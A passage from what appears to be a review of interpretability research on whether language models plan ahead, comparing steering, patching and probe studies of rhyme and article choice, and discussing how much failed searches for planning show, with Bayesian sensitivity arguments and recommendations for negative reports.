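In Gemma-3-27B, patching layer 33 at the line break redirected 63% of the rhymes, the most for any single layer. This figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The contrast with the other models is still clear.

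These two studies agree on where edits work. Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering vectors in the largest model of each family and saw the same pattern, with success rates of 85–95% at Gemma-3-27B's line break. Maar and colleagues could also steer that model well at the line break, and the only other model where they could was Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

Hanna and Ameisen edited individual features in Qwen-3 models at the end of a couplet's first line, suppressing those for its rhyme sound and strengthening those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The 40% probably understates how much the end of the line controls the rhyme, because their method misses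 many rhyme features. Ma and Rui replaced whole activations at the last word and redirected 73% of Qwen-3-14B's rhymes in the best layer.

Results from smaller models are consistent with this. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) studied four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme produced that poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin also strengthened a feature for a particular word at the line break. The model then began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. An edit at the line break can therefore strongly affect how the next line begins without changing anything that controls its rhyme.

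### Decodable but not in use

Ma and Rui also trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word, and the results were more favourable to the idea of planning at the line break. They measured how much better a probe did at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. It was also clear in the largest Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models, but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

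Yet in Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. Attention could have carried the sound of the last word to the line break without any later computation using it there.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap when they revisited the claim by Dong and colleagues that a model's activations at the end of a prompt reveal which animal will appear in its story. They trained similar probes, which worked well in some models. But when they replaced all the activations at the last token with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The activations the probes read were therefore seldom enough to determine the animal, though the model could still have stored a plan at earlier tokens, which the patch didn't change.

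### A plan or a source to consult

A poet might write most of a second line with no rhyme in mind and look back at the first line only when the second is nearly finished. If someone has meanwhile changed the last word of the first line from "wing" to "height", the poet will look for a rhyme for "height". The edit controls how the second line ends even though the poet never planned the ending.

A transformer can produce a rhyme without planning it in advance, because its attention can return to the last word of the first line at any point in the second. Steering or patching the activations at that word may therefore change information that the model uses only later, when it chooses the rhyme. Maar and colleagues treat successful interventions at that word as evidence that the model represents its planned rhyme there, but the interventions would also succeed if the model attended to the word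 only when choosing the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit of this kind in Qwen-3. Features that detect when the second line is about to end direct attention back to the end of the first line. The rhyme sound then passes to the second line and remains active until the model produces a rhyming word.

They tested the circuit by interfering with its timing. Strengthening the near-the-end features after only three tokens of the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too early. Sometimes a model produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". With the same features suppressed, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had rhymed before, although the lines were still fluent. This is good evidence that these models usually retrieve the rhyme late.

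Ma and Rui likewise describe most models as relying on the earlier rhyme word throughout. But their test for a planning site is whether a patch there redirects the rhyme, and by that test the rhyme word would count as one in nearly every model. Their reason for treating the line break differently must be that information there is no longer just part of reading the first line.

The evidence for a plan at the line break is stronger but incomplete. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui identified five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. From about layer 30 onward, patching the last word lost most of its effect. The network has evidently moved the information to the line break by then, but that information may be only the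 rhyme sound rather than a plan.

Another experiment by Maar and colleagues suggests that much of what Gemma represents at the line break is the rhyme sound. They steered the model at the line break to end its line with either "night" or "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Steering the model from one rhyme family to another worked better. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, researchers found features for particular words such as "rabbit".

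Gemma-3-27B also completed its couplets well when Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break. The same was true when they blocked only the last word, but not when they blocked both. The model therefore usually gets the rhyme from the line break, but it can use the last word instead.

### Do the earlier words suit the rhyme?

Unlike late consultation, backward planning shapes the words before the final one. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, and the prompts they list already supply the first three words of the second line. Their results therefore can't show whether the model shapes a line around its ending.

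Maar and colleagues tested this by taking a second line the model had written, removing its final word and the entire first line, and asking the model to continue. In one example, the first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Gemma-2-9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead. Most people could guess "light" from "bathed in a golden" without seeing the first line.

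In every model, the guess belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, which Maar and colleagues estimated from how often other rhyme families turned up. For lines written under steering, the guess matched the new rhyme about as often as it matched the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

Hanna and Ameisen instead compared how Qwen-3 models completed two versions of a couplet's second line, the original and one written under steering toward a new rhyme, each without its last word. The models still saw the first line, and the steering stayed on. If the steered wording suited the new rhyme better, the models should have reached that rhyme more often from it, but they reached it about equally often from both versions. With the steering off, the steered wording still led to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

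Steering still changed the wording. In the two largest models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. Hanna and Ameisen therefore distinguish between changing the words before a rhyme and making those words fit the rhyme.

The two tests differ mainly in what else could determine the last word:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
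|---|---|---|
| First line visible during the guess | No | Yes |
| Steering during the guess | Off | On, then off |
| Comparison | Other rhyme families | Original wording |
| Main weakness | The wording may suit the rhyme by accident | The rhyme cue may hide the effect of the wording |

In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could always get a rhyme from the steered features or the original first line. If that cue was strong enough, even wording that suited the rhyme well would have made little difference. So their negative result is evidence against strong backward planning, but it doesn't rule out a modest amount.

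The test by Maar and colleagues removes these cues, so it should detect smaller effects. But a shared topic can produce a positive result even without a plan. "Light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound. A steering vector averaged over lines that end in such words may make the model write about a golden glow, and a line about a golden glow often ends in "light" anyway. Their chance level doesn't correct for this.

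A simple control would build a steering vector from lines ending in "glow", "lamp" or "dusk", which have similar meanings but different sounds. If the resulting lines led to "light" almost as often, meaning would explain much of the result.

The test also removes only one word, so a model could pass by preparing only a short phrase. In another published example, steering changed "every trick" to "sun and rain". The words "sun and" lead up to "rain", but the model could have used the rhyme only just before it wrote them. In four such examples from Gemma-2-9B, changing the output of two attention heads recovered 59–93% of the steering's effect. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually influence the output only near the end of the second line.

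Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of such short plans in Qwen-3. Most couplet circuits used only sounds, but a few contained a feature for a particular word, such as "night", before the model had finished writing "in the night". When the researchers strengthened these features while models continued simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote fitting phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the chosen word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

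The two studies are therefore compatible if Qwen-3-14B sometimes prepares the last few words of a line but rarely the whole line. Maar and colleagues' claim of universal planning would then be true only for planning the last few words.

### "An" before "accountant"

The studies also seem to disagree about the choice between "a" and "an", where the planned word is only two tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen tested models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes chose "an" correctly, and only the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time.

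The smaller models can fail even when they can work out the answer. In a related task, a model reads that there were some dogs and that all but one left, then has to continue "Now there". Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen then altered the features for the planned noun. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely when the models had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely when the models had failed to choose it, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both effects shrank when the researchers froze all the other features. The representation of "accountant" therefore seems to act partly through separate features for the article, and the middle-sized models already have some of this mechanism.

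Maar and colleagues asked models questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale", and steered the models from one answer towards the other at the end of the question. All 23 models shifted towards the article that the new noun required. This is a much lower standard than producing "an" reliably, because a model that nearly always produces "a" can meet it if steering makes it produce "an" slightly more often.

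The prompts may also have mattered. Maar and colleagues showed the model one example with "a" and one with "an". Hanna and Ameisen showed it one randomly chosen example, and 77% of their nouns take "a".

The article could also shift for a simpler reason. The difference between activations for "elephant" and "whale" questions may already include a signal for "an" or "a", so steering could change the article directly, without changing a planned noun.

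Maar and colleagues tested a similar possibility in Gemma-3-27B, using questions such as how many keys remain after four of seven are lost. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to produce "is" or "are" before the number. For this question, steering towards the answer "1" produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead wrote "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have carried information about the number as well as the verb.

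The results for all the test questions are less favourable:

| Steering | New verb | New number |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| From 1 to 3 | 52.8% | 0% |

In the second row, steering often changed the verb but never the number, as one would expect if it acted on the verb directly. A changed verb or article is therefore not enough to establish that a planned answer influenced that word, although the successful example with the keys shows that a planned answer can influence the verb.

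### An experiment that could settle it

The best way to distinguish planning from looking back at the first line late in the second would be to edit the first line's stored activations for only part of the second line. The model reads these activations again for every new token, so researchers can replace them at one point and restore them at another. Maar and colleagues ran a similar test, but they blocked attention to the end of the first line for the whole of the second.

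Each group could contribute part of the method. The experiment should use the same couplets in Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, and patch the last word and the line break both separately and together. To measure how well the wording suits a rhyme, a separate model should guess the last word without seeing the first line. The two explanations make different predictions:

| When the edit is active | The model consults the rhyme late | The model plans the line around the rhyme |
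|---|---|---|
| First half of the line only | The first half suits the new rhyme no better than before | The first half suits the new rhyme better |
| Last few words only | The new rhyme appears as often as with a full-length edit | The new rhyme appears less often, because the first half suits the old one |

The first row matters most, because a strong edit near the end could override a plan. Researchers could also move the start and end of the edit one word at a time to measure how many words before the rhyme the preparation begins, which would replace the argument over whether the model plans at all.

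The experiment would still need the control for meaning, since a change of topic could also make the first half suit the new rhyme. If the wording adapted early to the sound and not just to the topic, that would be good evidence that the model planned backward over most of a line, but it wouldn't show that the model compared several possible lines.

### Measuring shared information

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure how far ahead a model plans without using probes or edits. They trained small transformers of their own and calculated the mutual information between activations from before the output and activations at later steps. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

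I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over every combination of values, and p stands for probability. Suppose A is one of two equally common internal states, and B is a later turn, left or right with equal probability. If A and B are unrelated, their mutual information is 0. If one state always precedes a left turn and the other always precedes a right turn, it is 1 bit. If each state precedes its usual turn 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits.

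The method requires counting how often values occur together, which is impossible with raw activations because they almost never repeat. In one task, the activations for a single prompt contained about 590,000 numbers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress the activations for each prompt into one of 256 codes and reconstruct them from that code. This loses a lot of information, and in that task the typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original. On artificial data with known mutual information, the codes still preserved the order of the mutual information values from lowest to highest. The researchers warn that their values are useful only for comparisons within one setting and do not measure planning directly.

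Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared two kinds of task. In an invented grammar, where each token depends mostly on its neighbours, the information that the activations before the output shared with later steps fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens. The other task was to find a path through a graph from node 1 to node 2, given the graph's connections in random order. In this task, the shared information remained high for later nodes. In the shorter version, with two unknown nodes on the path, it was higher for the second unknown node than for the first. The researchers suggest that the network works backward from the goal.

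This may be right, but the measure has the same problem as the edits to the rhyme word. The activations before the output contain the list of connections, and the network can use that list again at every later step. Both sets of activations would therefore share information about the path even if the network hadn't worked it out in advance.

They also asked whether the network keeps track of paths it doesn't take. Every graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy that led elsewhere, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the network had found one correct path, the researchers compared the information its earlier activations held about the other correct path with the information they held about a decoy:

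| Training | Shorter paths | Longer paths |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.6 times as much | 1.45 times as much |
| Predict several tokens at once | 6.3 times as much | 1.8 times as much |

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret this as awareness of alternative branches. A simpler explanation is that the network represents which nodes are next to the goal, which always has the label 2. Such a node appears on every correct path and on no decoy. It is one of two unknown nodes on a short path but one of four on a long path, which might explain why the ratio is smaller for long paths. Calculating the same ratio for an untrained network would show how much of it comes from the map alone. Even a high ratio would not show that the network searches, because it might never compare the two paths.

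The difference between the grammar and the graphs is more useful for the dispute over rhymes, because it suggests that how far ahead a network prepares depends on what the task rewards. Hanna and Ameisen similarly conclude that Qwen-3 learns to plan bit by bit, with separate mechanisms for separate tasks. A model may prepare a noun before choosing its article and still leave most rhymes until the end of the line, so finding planning in one of these tasks, or finding none, doesn't establish the same for the other.

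| Study | Test | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of a line or question; guessing the last word without the first line | 23 open models, 1–32 billion parameters | Implicit planning in all of them |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Feature circuits; steering rhyme features and comparing the wording before the rhyme | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion parameters | Reliable planning for "an" only at 14 billion; little backward planning in couplets |
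| Ma and Rui | Probes and patching at the last word and line break; final rhyme only | 14 open models, 0.6–70 billion parameters | A planning site at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Steering and patching at the line break | Four open models, 0.6–2.6 billion parameters | No plan found at the line break |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Mutual information between earlier and later activations | Small transformers trained for the study | Planning horizon depends on the task; some information about unused paths |

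## How much a failed search for planning shows

Several searches for a planned rhyme found nothing at the line break. How strongly this counts against planning depends on how likely each search was to detect a plan if there was one. Researchers seldom report this probability, which is called the test's sensitivity.

### Putting a number on a negative result

Bayes' rule shows how much a negative result should change our minds. Let p be the probability that a network plans, as judged before the test. Let s be the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, which is how often the test reports planning in networks that don't plan. After a negative result,

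probability of planning = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 200 networks plan, and a test detects planning in 60% of those that do, with no false alarms. The test misses 40 of the networks that plan and gives a negative result for all 100 that don't. So 40 of the 140 networks with a negative result, or 29%, do plan.

The same result would lower a starting probability of 90% to 78%, and one of 10% to 4%. A negative result is less informative if the test also gives false positives. If it gave them for 20% of the networks that don't plan, a negative result would lower a starting probability of 50% to 33% instead of 29%.

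Repeating the search helps a great deal if the tests are independent, meaning that a planner missed by one test is no more likely to be missed by the next. Ten such tests would all miss a planner with probability 0.4¹⁰, and ten negative results would leave a probability of about 0.01% that the network plans.

But real tests share assumptions. For example, most probes look for a weighted sum of activations, and would all miss a plan stored in another form. Suppose that a fifth of the ways a network might plan are invisible to every test in use. For each test's overall sensitivity to remain 60%, it must detect 75% of the visible ones.

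| Negative results | All tests independent | A fifth of mechanisms invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 16.7% |

The right-hand column can never fall below 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or about 17%. Three negative results bring it close to that minimum, and after that only a new kind of test is worth running.

Nobody knows how much planning interpretability methods miss, and estimates of their sensitivity are rough. The method that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning the rhyme "rabbit" gave satisfying insight in about a quarter of cases. If it detected planning at the same rate, one negative result would lower a 50% probability of planning only to 43%.

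### Internal states that a probe can't tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formally explains why some mechanisms stay invisible. Any observer sorts inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart, which Mahran calls a partition. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the network's internal states must differ. But if the readings are the same, either the states are the same or the probe has merged two different ones. A probe that merges states can therefore prove that a network makes a distinction, but not that it fails to make one. Only a probe that loses no information about the activations it reads can prove that a distinction is absent, and only from those activations.

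A linear probe might sort planned moves into five classes: up, down, left, right and never. It computes five weighted sums of an activation vector's 768 numbers, so its scores depend on at most five of 768 independent directions. The activations can change along the other 763 without altering any of the scores. If the activations for two plans differ only along those 763 directions, the probe gives the same scores for both.

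The probe is stronger than this suggests, because training searches for the five most useful directions. A well-trained probe's failure is evidence against any linear code for the property at that place in the network. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, it is not evidence about other codes or places.

A network can easily use a code that a linear probe can't read. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and the network plans "up" when they are equal and "down" when they differ. Neither activation alone indicates the plan, and a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the two, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Multiplying the activations gives +1 for "up" and −1 for "down".

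Mahran also proves that an additional observer improves the joint test only if it distinguishes at least one pair of inputs that none of the others distinguishes. Running the same trained probe on more prompts can't do this.

Behavioural tests have a similar limit. A network that makes every distinction a simpler one makes could in principle behave exactly like it, so a planner could make the same moves as a heuristic. No purely behavioural test would then tell them apart.

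These results concern proof, but a negative result can be strong evidence without being proof. If most plans in real networks have a linear code, a linear probe could have high sensitivity even though it merges many states. The theorem doesn't address whether most plans do have a linear code, which is a factual question.

### A null result and two attempts to repair it

Sion's *Before the Choice* reports a search that found nothing and investigates why. The study used Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight language model with 31 billion parameters. Each prompt described a small graph with two possible first moves, A and B, and rewards at the ends of the routes. The model had to answer with one letter. Sion tested whether the second state on the route the model did not choose could be read from its activations just before the answer.

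This bears on search more than on look-ahead, because a network that looked ahead only along its chosen route would contain no trace of the other route. The model did the task well enough for the question to make sense, choosing correctly in 60 of 60 graphs with two-step routes and in 48 of 60 with the four-step routes used in the main test.

Sion tested pairs of graphs that differed on the unchosen route but had the same best first move. To succeed on a pair, the probe had to pick the right state from six candidates in both graphs, which random guessing would do in about 2.8% of pairs. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, succeeded in 19.5%. Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance and ran the test only once.

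This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe had almost no chance of succeeding. It compared the activations with fixed representations of the candidates' labels, taken out of context, and could not reliably identify even the first state on the chosen route, which the prompt named explicitly. Simple linear probes, by contrast, could decode the model's choice from its activations with 97–100% accuracy. If the sensitivity was close to zero, then by Bayes' rule a negative result should leave a prior probability of 50% almost unchanged, and testing more pairs would not have made the probe more sensitive.

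Sion then represented each label by the model's activations at the point where it read that label. The probe now found the right state in both graphs for up to 69% of pairs. This result was also uninformative, because that depth had only two states, one on each route. Identifying the chosen state was therefore enough to find the other by elimination, and a control that did this succeeded for 82% of pairs.

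In a third design, the unchosen route had two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The second graph in each pair swapped them and left the chosen route unchanged. In the main version, the changed lines came after the text from which Sion took the label representations, so those representations were identical in both graphs. A decoder that used only the labels and the model's choice would have to give the same answer for both graphs, so it could be right only half the time.

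Sion also required the probe to pass positive controls, cases in which the information was known to be available. In the first control, the probe had to pick out the first state on the chosen route from 12 candidates with at least 80% accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.9% at layer 56 and 75.2% at layer 40. With more training data, it reached 88.6% on new graphs. It also identified the continuation of the chosen route with 75.6% accuracy.

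On the unchosen route, the accuracy of this improved probe was 52.1%, with a p-value of 0.18. That means a result at least this good would occur about 18% of the time if the probe had no relevant information. Sion claims neither that the model represents the unchosen route nor that it doesn't, for several reasons:

- The controls show that the probe can read some facts about the chosen route, but it might still miss a different code for the other route.
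- A new test with about 600 families of graphs would have had only a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of two percentage points. With a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, a negative would have lowered a probability of 50% only to 40%. Sion decided not to run it.
- When the changed lines came before the labels, accuracy rose to 70.3%. The probe could then combine the labels' representations with the activations before the answer, so this doesn't show where the information was.
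- Even a clear success would not have shown planning, because a model could work backward from the rewards in the prompt or encode the graph without simulating a route.

The null result is evidence against a strong signal in the main version. The reported interval, 48.0% to 55.7%, is well below the accuracy on the chosen route, although the two figures come from different sets of graphs.

Sion also nearly used a rule prone to false alarms in the third design. The rule compared the share of pairs with both answers correct to 25%, the rate expected by chance if the two answers were independent. But the correct answer switches within each pair, so a decoder that always gives opposite answers gets both right half the time by chance. In simulations of this case, the rule produced a false positive every time. Sion replaced it before collecting the data.

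### Why a test can miss a plan

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong concept | Probe for several versions of the property |
| Wrong layer or position | Search all of them, then confirm the result on new data |
| Nonlinear code | Add a nonlinear probe, with enough data and a random-label control |
| Inputs that never call for planning | Use problems that the network solves and simple heuristics don't |
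| Backup pathways | Ablate suspected backups together with the main components, at several strengths |

A search can fail because it looks for the wrong concept. The best-known case comes from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs and flip those that they enclose. Researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves and tried to read the board from its activations. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" was wrong at least 20% of the time, and *Emergent World Representations* (2022) concluded that any internal board had no simple linear form.

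Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed instead for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 99%. The network's code resembles the example with two activations, because colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe could combine the two and read the colours with about 98% accuracy. A probe's failure can therefore be explained either by the wrong choice of concept or by a nonlinear code, and both explanations can be correct.

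The original probe's score of 75% showed nothing beyond what the list of moves gave away, even though always guessing the most common answer gives less than 50%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built a baseline that knew which player had placed each disc but never worked out any flips, and it was right 80% of the time.

A search can miss planning by looking at the wrong layer or position. In Sion's control, changing the layer raised the result from 39.9% to 75.2%. A search can also wrongly suggest planning, because some models carry a decodable rhyme at the line break without using it there. Searching every layer makes false alarms more likely, so the final test needs new data.

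A linear probe may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes did in several languages. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a flexible probe may succeed by working out the structure itself instead of reading it from the network.

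A nonlinear probe can also do worse than a linear one when there is little data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for social bias in 72 settings with 300 examples each. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A common type of nonlinear probe typically scored 0.068 lower than the linear probe, and small neural networks scored 0.015 lower. If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear probe trained on a few hundred examples also finds nothing, the second result adds little evidence.

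**Inputs that never call for planning.** Garg's method helps to identify these. It places each probe score between a floor, which is the best prediction from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction from the whole input:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is close to the ceiling, as it was for the second turn in the invented maze, no probe score can show that the network computed anything beyond those features. In open-ended writing, the ceiling may be low instead, because a word that depends on random sampling can't be predicted even from complete knowledge of the prompt.

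A probe's score can also fall because its ceiling falls. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserved. Under new conditions the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the range between floor and ceiling, the score rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so its fall did not show that the networks had lost the information. Similarly, a lower probe score in poetry than in chess would not by itself show that a language model plans less than a chess network.

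For a failed search to be informative, the network must also be able to solve the problems. Sion rejected three other language models because they chose correctly on only 55–61% of the two-step graphs, where guessing would give 50%. Finding no plan in those models would have shown little about models that can do the task.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how well GPT-2 small can compensate for an ablation. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". The model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all of them together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

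To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each of the other heads, first with the three main heads in place and then without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are gone. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact network. But the main heads must already be known, so the method can't help when a search has found nothing.

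Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something else fails. They gradually weakened the main signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false. If backups switched on, their contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak enough. But 68 of the 81 later components measured responded roughly in proportion to the weakening, and 52 of these had already been opposing the main signal before it was weakened. Removing the signal also removes much of their opposition, which looks like repair.

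The two accounts may fit different components. Under either account, a single ablation can make an important component look minor, so it is worth removing several components at once and varying the strength of the ablation.

Another form of redundancy is a second copy of the same information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for this by removing the directions that a board probe used and training a new probe. It reports that accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the same as guessing among three classes. This rules out a second linear copy in the layer tested, but not a nonlinear copy or one elsewhere.

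### Testing the test on networks that plan

Sion's controls checked whether the probe could read facts about the chosen route. A stronger control is a whole network known to plan. The Sokoban agent is a good candidate because Taufeeque and colleagues have labelled many of the channels that hold its plans. They call it a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of harder cases. The tree-climbing transformer could serve as a control for look-ahead, but not for search.

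Researchers can also build a network around a known mechanism. Tracr compiles human-written programs into transformer weights, so the function of each part is known in advance. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) checks measurement methods using Tracr networks and deliberately planted interactions. A small planning program compiled this way would be a useful control for methods of detecting planning.

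Training a language model to plan is more realistic but gives less certainty about what it has learned. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that most of its fine-tuned models produced nearly optimal plans for new problems of a familiar kind. Linear probes could predict from the models' activations whether an action was valid. But an action can be valid in the current state without being part of any plan, so researchers would need to test these models with interventions on future steps before using them as positive controls.

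The best procedure would mix planners with networks that don't plan, and keep the testers from knowing which is which. The share of planners detected estimates the sensitivity, and the share of other networks flagged estimates the false-alarm rate.

A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of a test's sensitivity. If a test detects six of ten planners, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 26% to 88%. If the test gives no false alarms, a negative result would lower a 50% probability that a network plans to between 11% and 42%. Even a test that detects all ten might miss as many as 26% of similar planners. It would have to detect 59 in a row to rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

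These calculations assume that the controls resemble the planners found in practice. This is the weakest part of the argument, because testers can use as controls only planners that they know how to build or already understand. *Mechanistic Tomography* acknowledges that natural mechanisms may break the assumptions behind its planted ones. If the controls are easier to detect than natural planners, the test will look more sensitive than it is, and the invisible fifth will never appear among the controls. Failing to detect a control is therefore strong evidence that a test is poor, but detecting one is weaker evidence that the test is good.

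### What to include in a negative report

Garg recommends reporting the floor, the ceiling and the share recovered, and choosing the comparison before looking at the scores. Sion asks for a clearly defined target, a stated place of measurement and controls that the probe has passed. A negative report about planning needs these and a few other things:

- The exact claim under test, such as "no representation of the third move affects the first" rather than "the network doesn't plan".
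- Every concept, layer and position that the researchers searched, and which of these choices they made in advance.
- Evidence that the network solves the chosen problems and that simple heuristics don't.
- The floor and ceiling for each probe score.
- The sensitivity and false-alarm rate on control networks, with their uncertainty, and the smallest effect that the test would usually detect.
- The results of ablating likely backups together and at several strengths.
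- The kinds of planning mechanism that none of the tests could have detected.

Readers can choose their own starting odds that a network plans and, after a failed search, multiply them by (1 − s) / (1 − f), where s is the test's sensitivity and f is its false-alarm rate. This factor is 0.4 for a test with 60% sensitivity and no false alarms. A report therefore doesn't have to settle how likely planning was before the search. People who disagree about whether a network plans can still agree on the factor, and if they can't, they disagree about how good the test is.

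## What it would take to show that planning is absent

Failing to find planning in a network can make it less likely that the network plans, but can't rule it out, and if all the tests miss the same kinds of planning, running more of them hardly helps. To rule planning out, researchers would need an argument that doesn't depend on having looked in the right place. They could try to explain everything the network does without appealing to planning, show that it has too few steps of computation to plan, prove a theorem about its weights, or settle for a narrower claim.

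The absence of planning is not hard to show in a small enough network. The invented cart network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 9, so there are only 10,000 possible maps. Somebody could run it on all of them and save every activation, leaving no other inputs or activations to search. Any remaining disagreement would be about definitions, such as whether reading a number off the map counts as predicting a consequence. Absence is harder to show in larger networks because nobody can run a chess network on every position or a language model on every text.

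### Explaining everything without planning

One way to show that a network doesn't plan is to explain everything it does with a mechanism that involves no planning. The maze network that fills in dead ends comes closest to this, but its explanation failed when the starting square could be anywhere, so it left out part of what even this simple network was doing.

One way to measure an explanation's coverage is to count how many of the network's outputs it predicts. Suppose a set of heuristics predicts 99% of a chess network's moves. If the exceptions occurred at random, a game in which the network makes 40 moves would have a 33% chance of including at least one. But the exceptions are probably concentrated in positions where heuristics give the wrong move, since an explanation made of heuristics would fail there. Planning is most useful in those same positions, so most of it could occur in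 the unexplained 1% of moves.

Researchers can also measure coverage inside the network by removing every component that the explanation omits and checking whether the output stays the same. If it does, the explained components are sufficient on those inputs. The removed components may still matter under other conditions, like the backup heads that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also discusses. For example, a planner among the removed components could agree with the heuristics on every tested input and make a difference only on others.

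The result also depends on how researchers intervene. If an output requires several components to work together, researchers can find them all by corrupting one at a time in a normal run, because corrupting any one spoils the output. If they instead restore one at a time in a corrupted run, they find only the last, because an earlier component still has to combine with others that remain corrupted.

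In practice, analyses often leave much of a network's computation unexplained. Mini and colleagues missed some of the cheese-related circuits in a network that steers a mouse through a maze, and the method that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme was informative for only about a quarter of prompts.

Many explanations of language models also describe a simpler stand-in, such as a transcoder, rather than the model itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features of such stand-ins survive a change of wording. They compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. For one stand-in for GPT-2, the overlap in the worst layer was equivalent to about 8 of the 20 features. The overlap was about 2 when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. Most other stand-ins had more overlap, and the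 differences were partly due to the models themselves, since a one-word change altered the predicted next word in 21% of cases. Still, an explanation of a model's behaviour on one sentence may not apply to a paraphrase.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation with no remainder may still have rivals. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals the second input. Component A copies the second input. Component B copies the first, and component C is 1 when the two inputs differ. A alone gives the right output, but so does a comparison of B with C:

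| First input (B) | Second input (A) | Do the inputs differ? (C) | Do B and C differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
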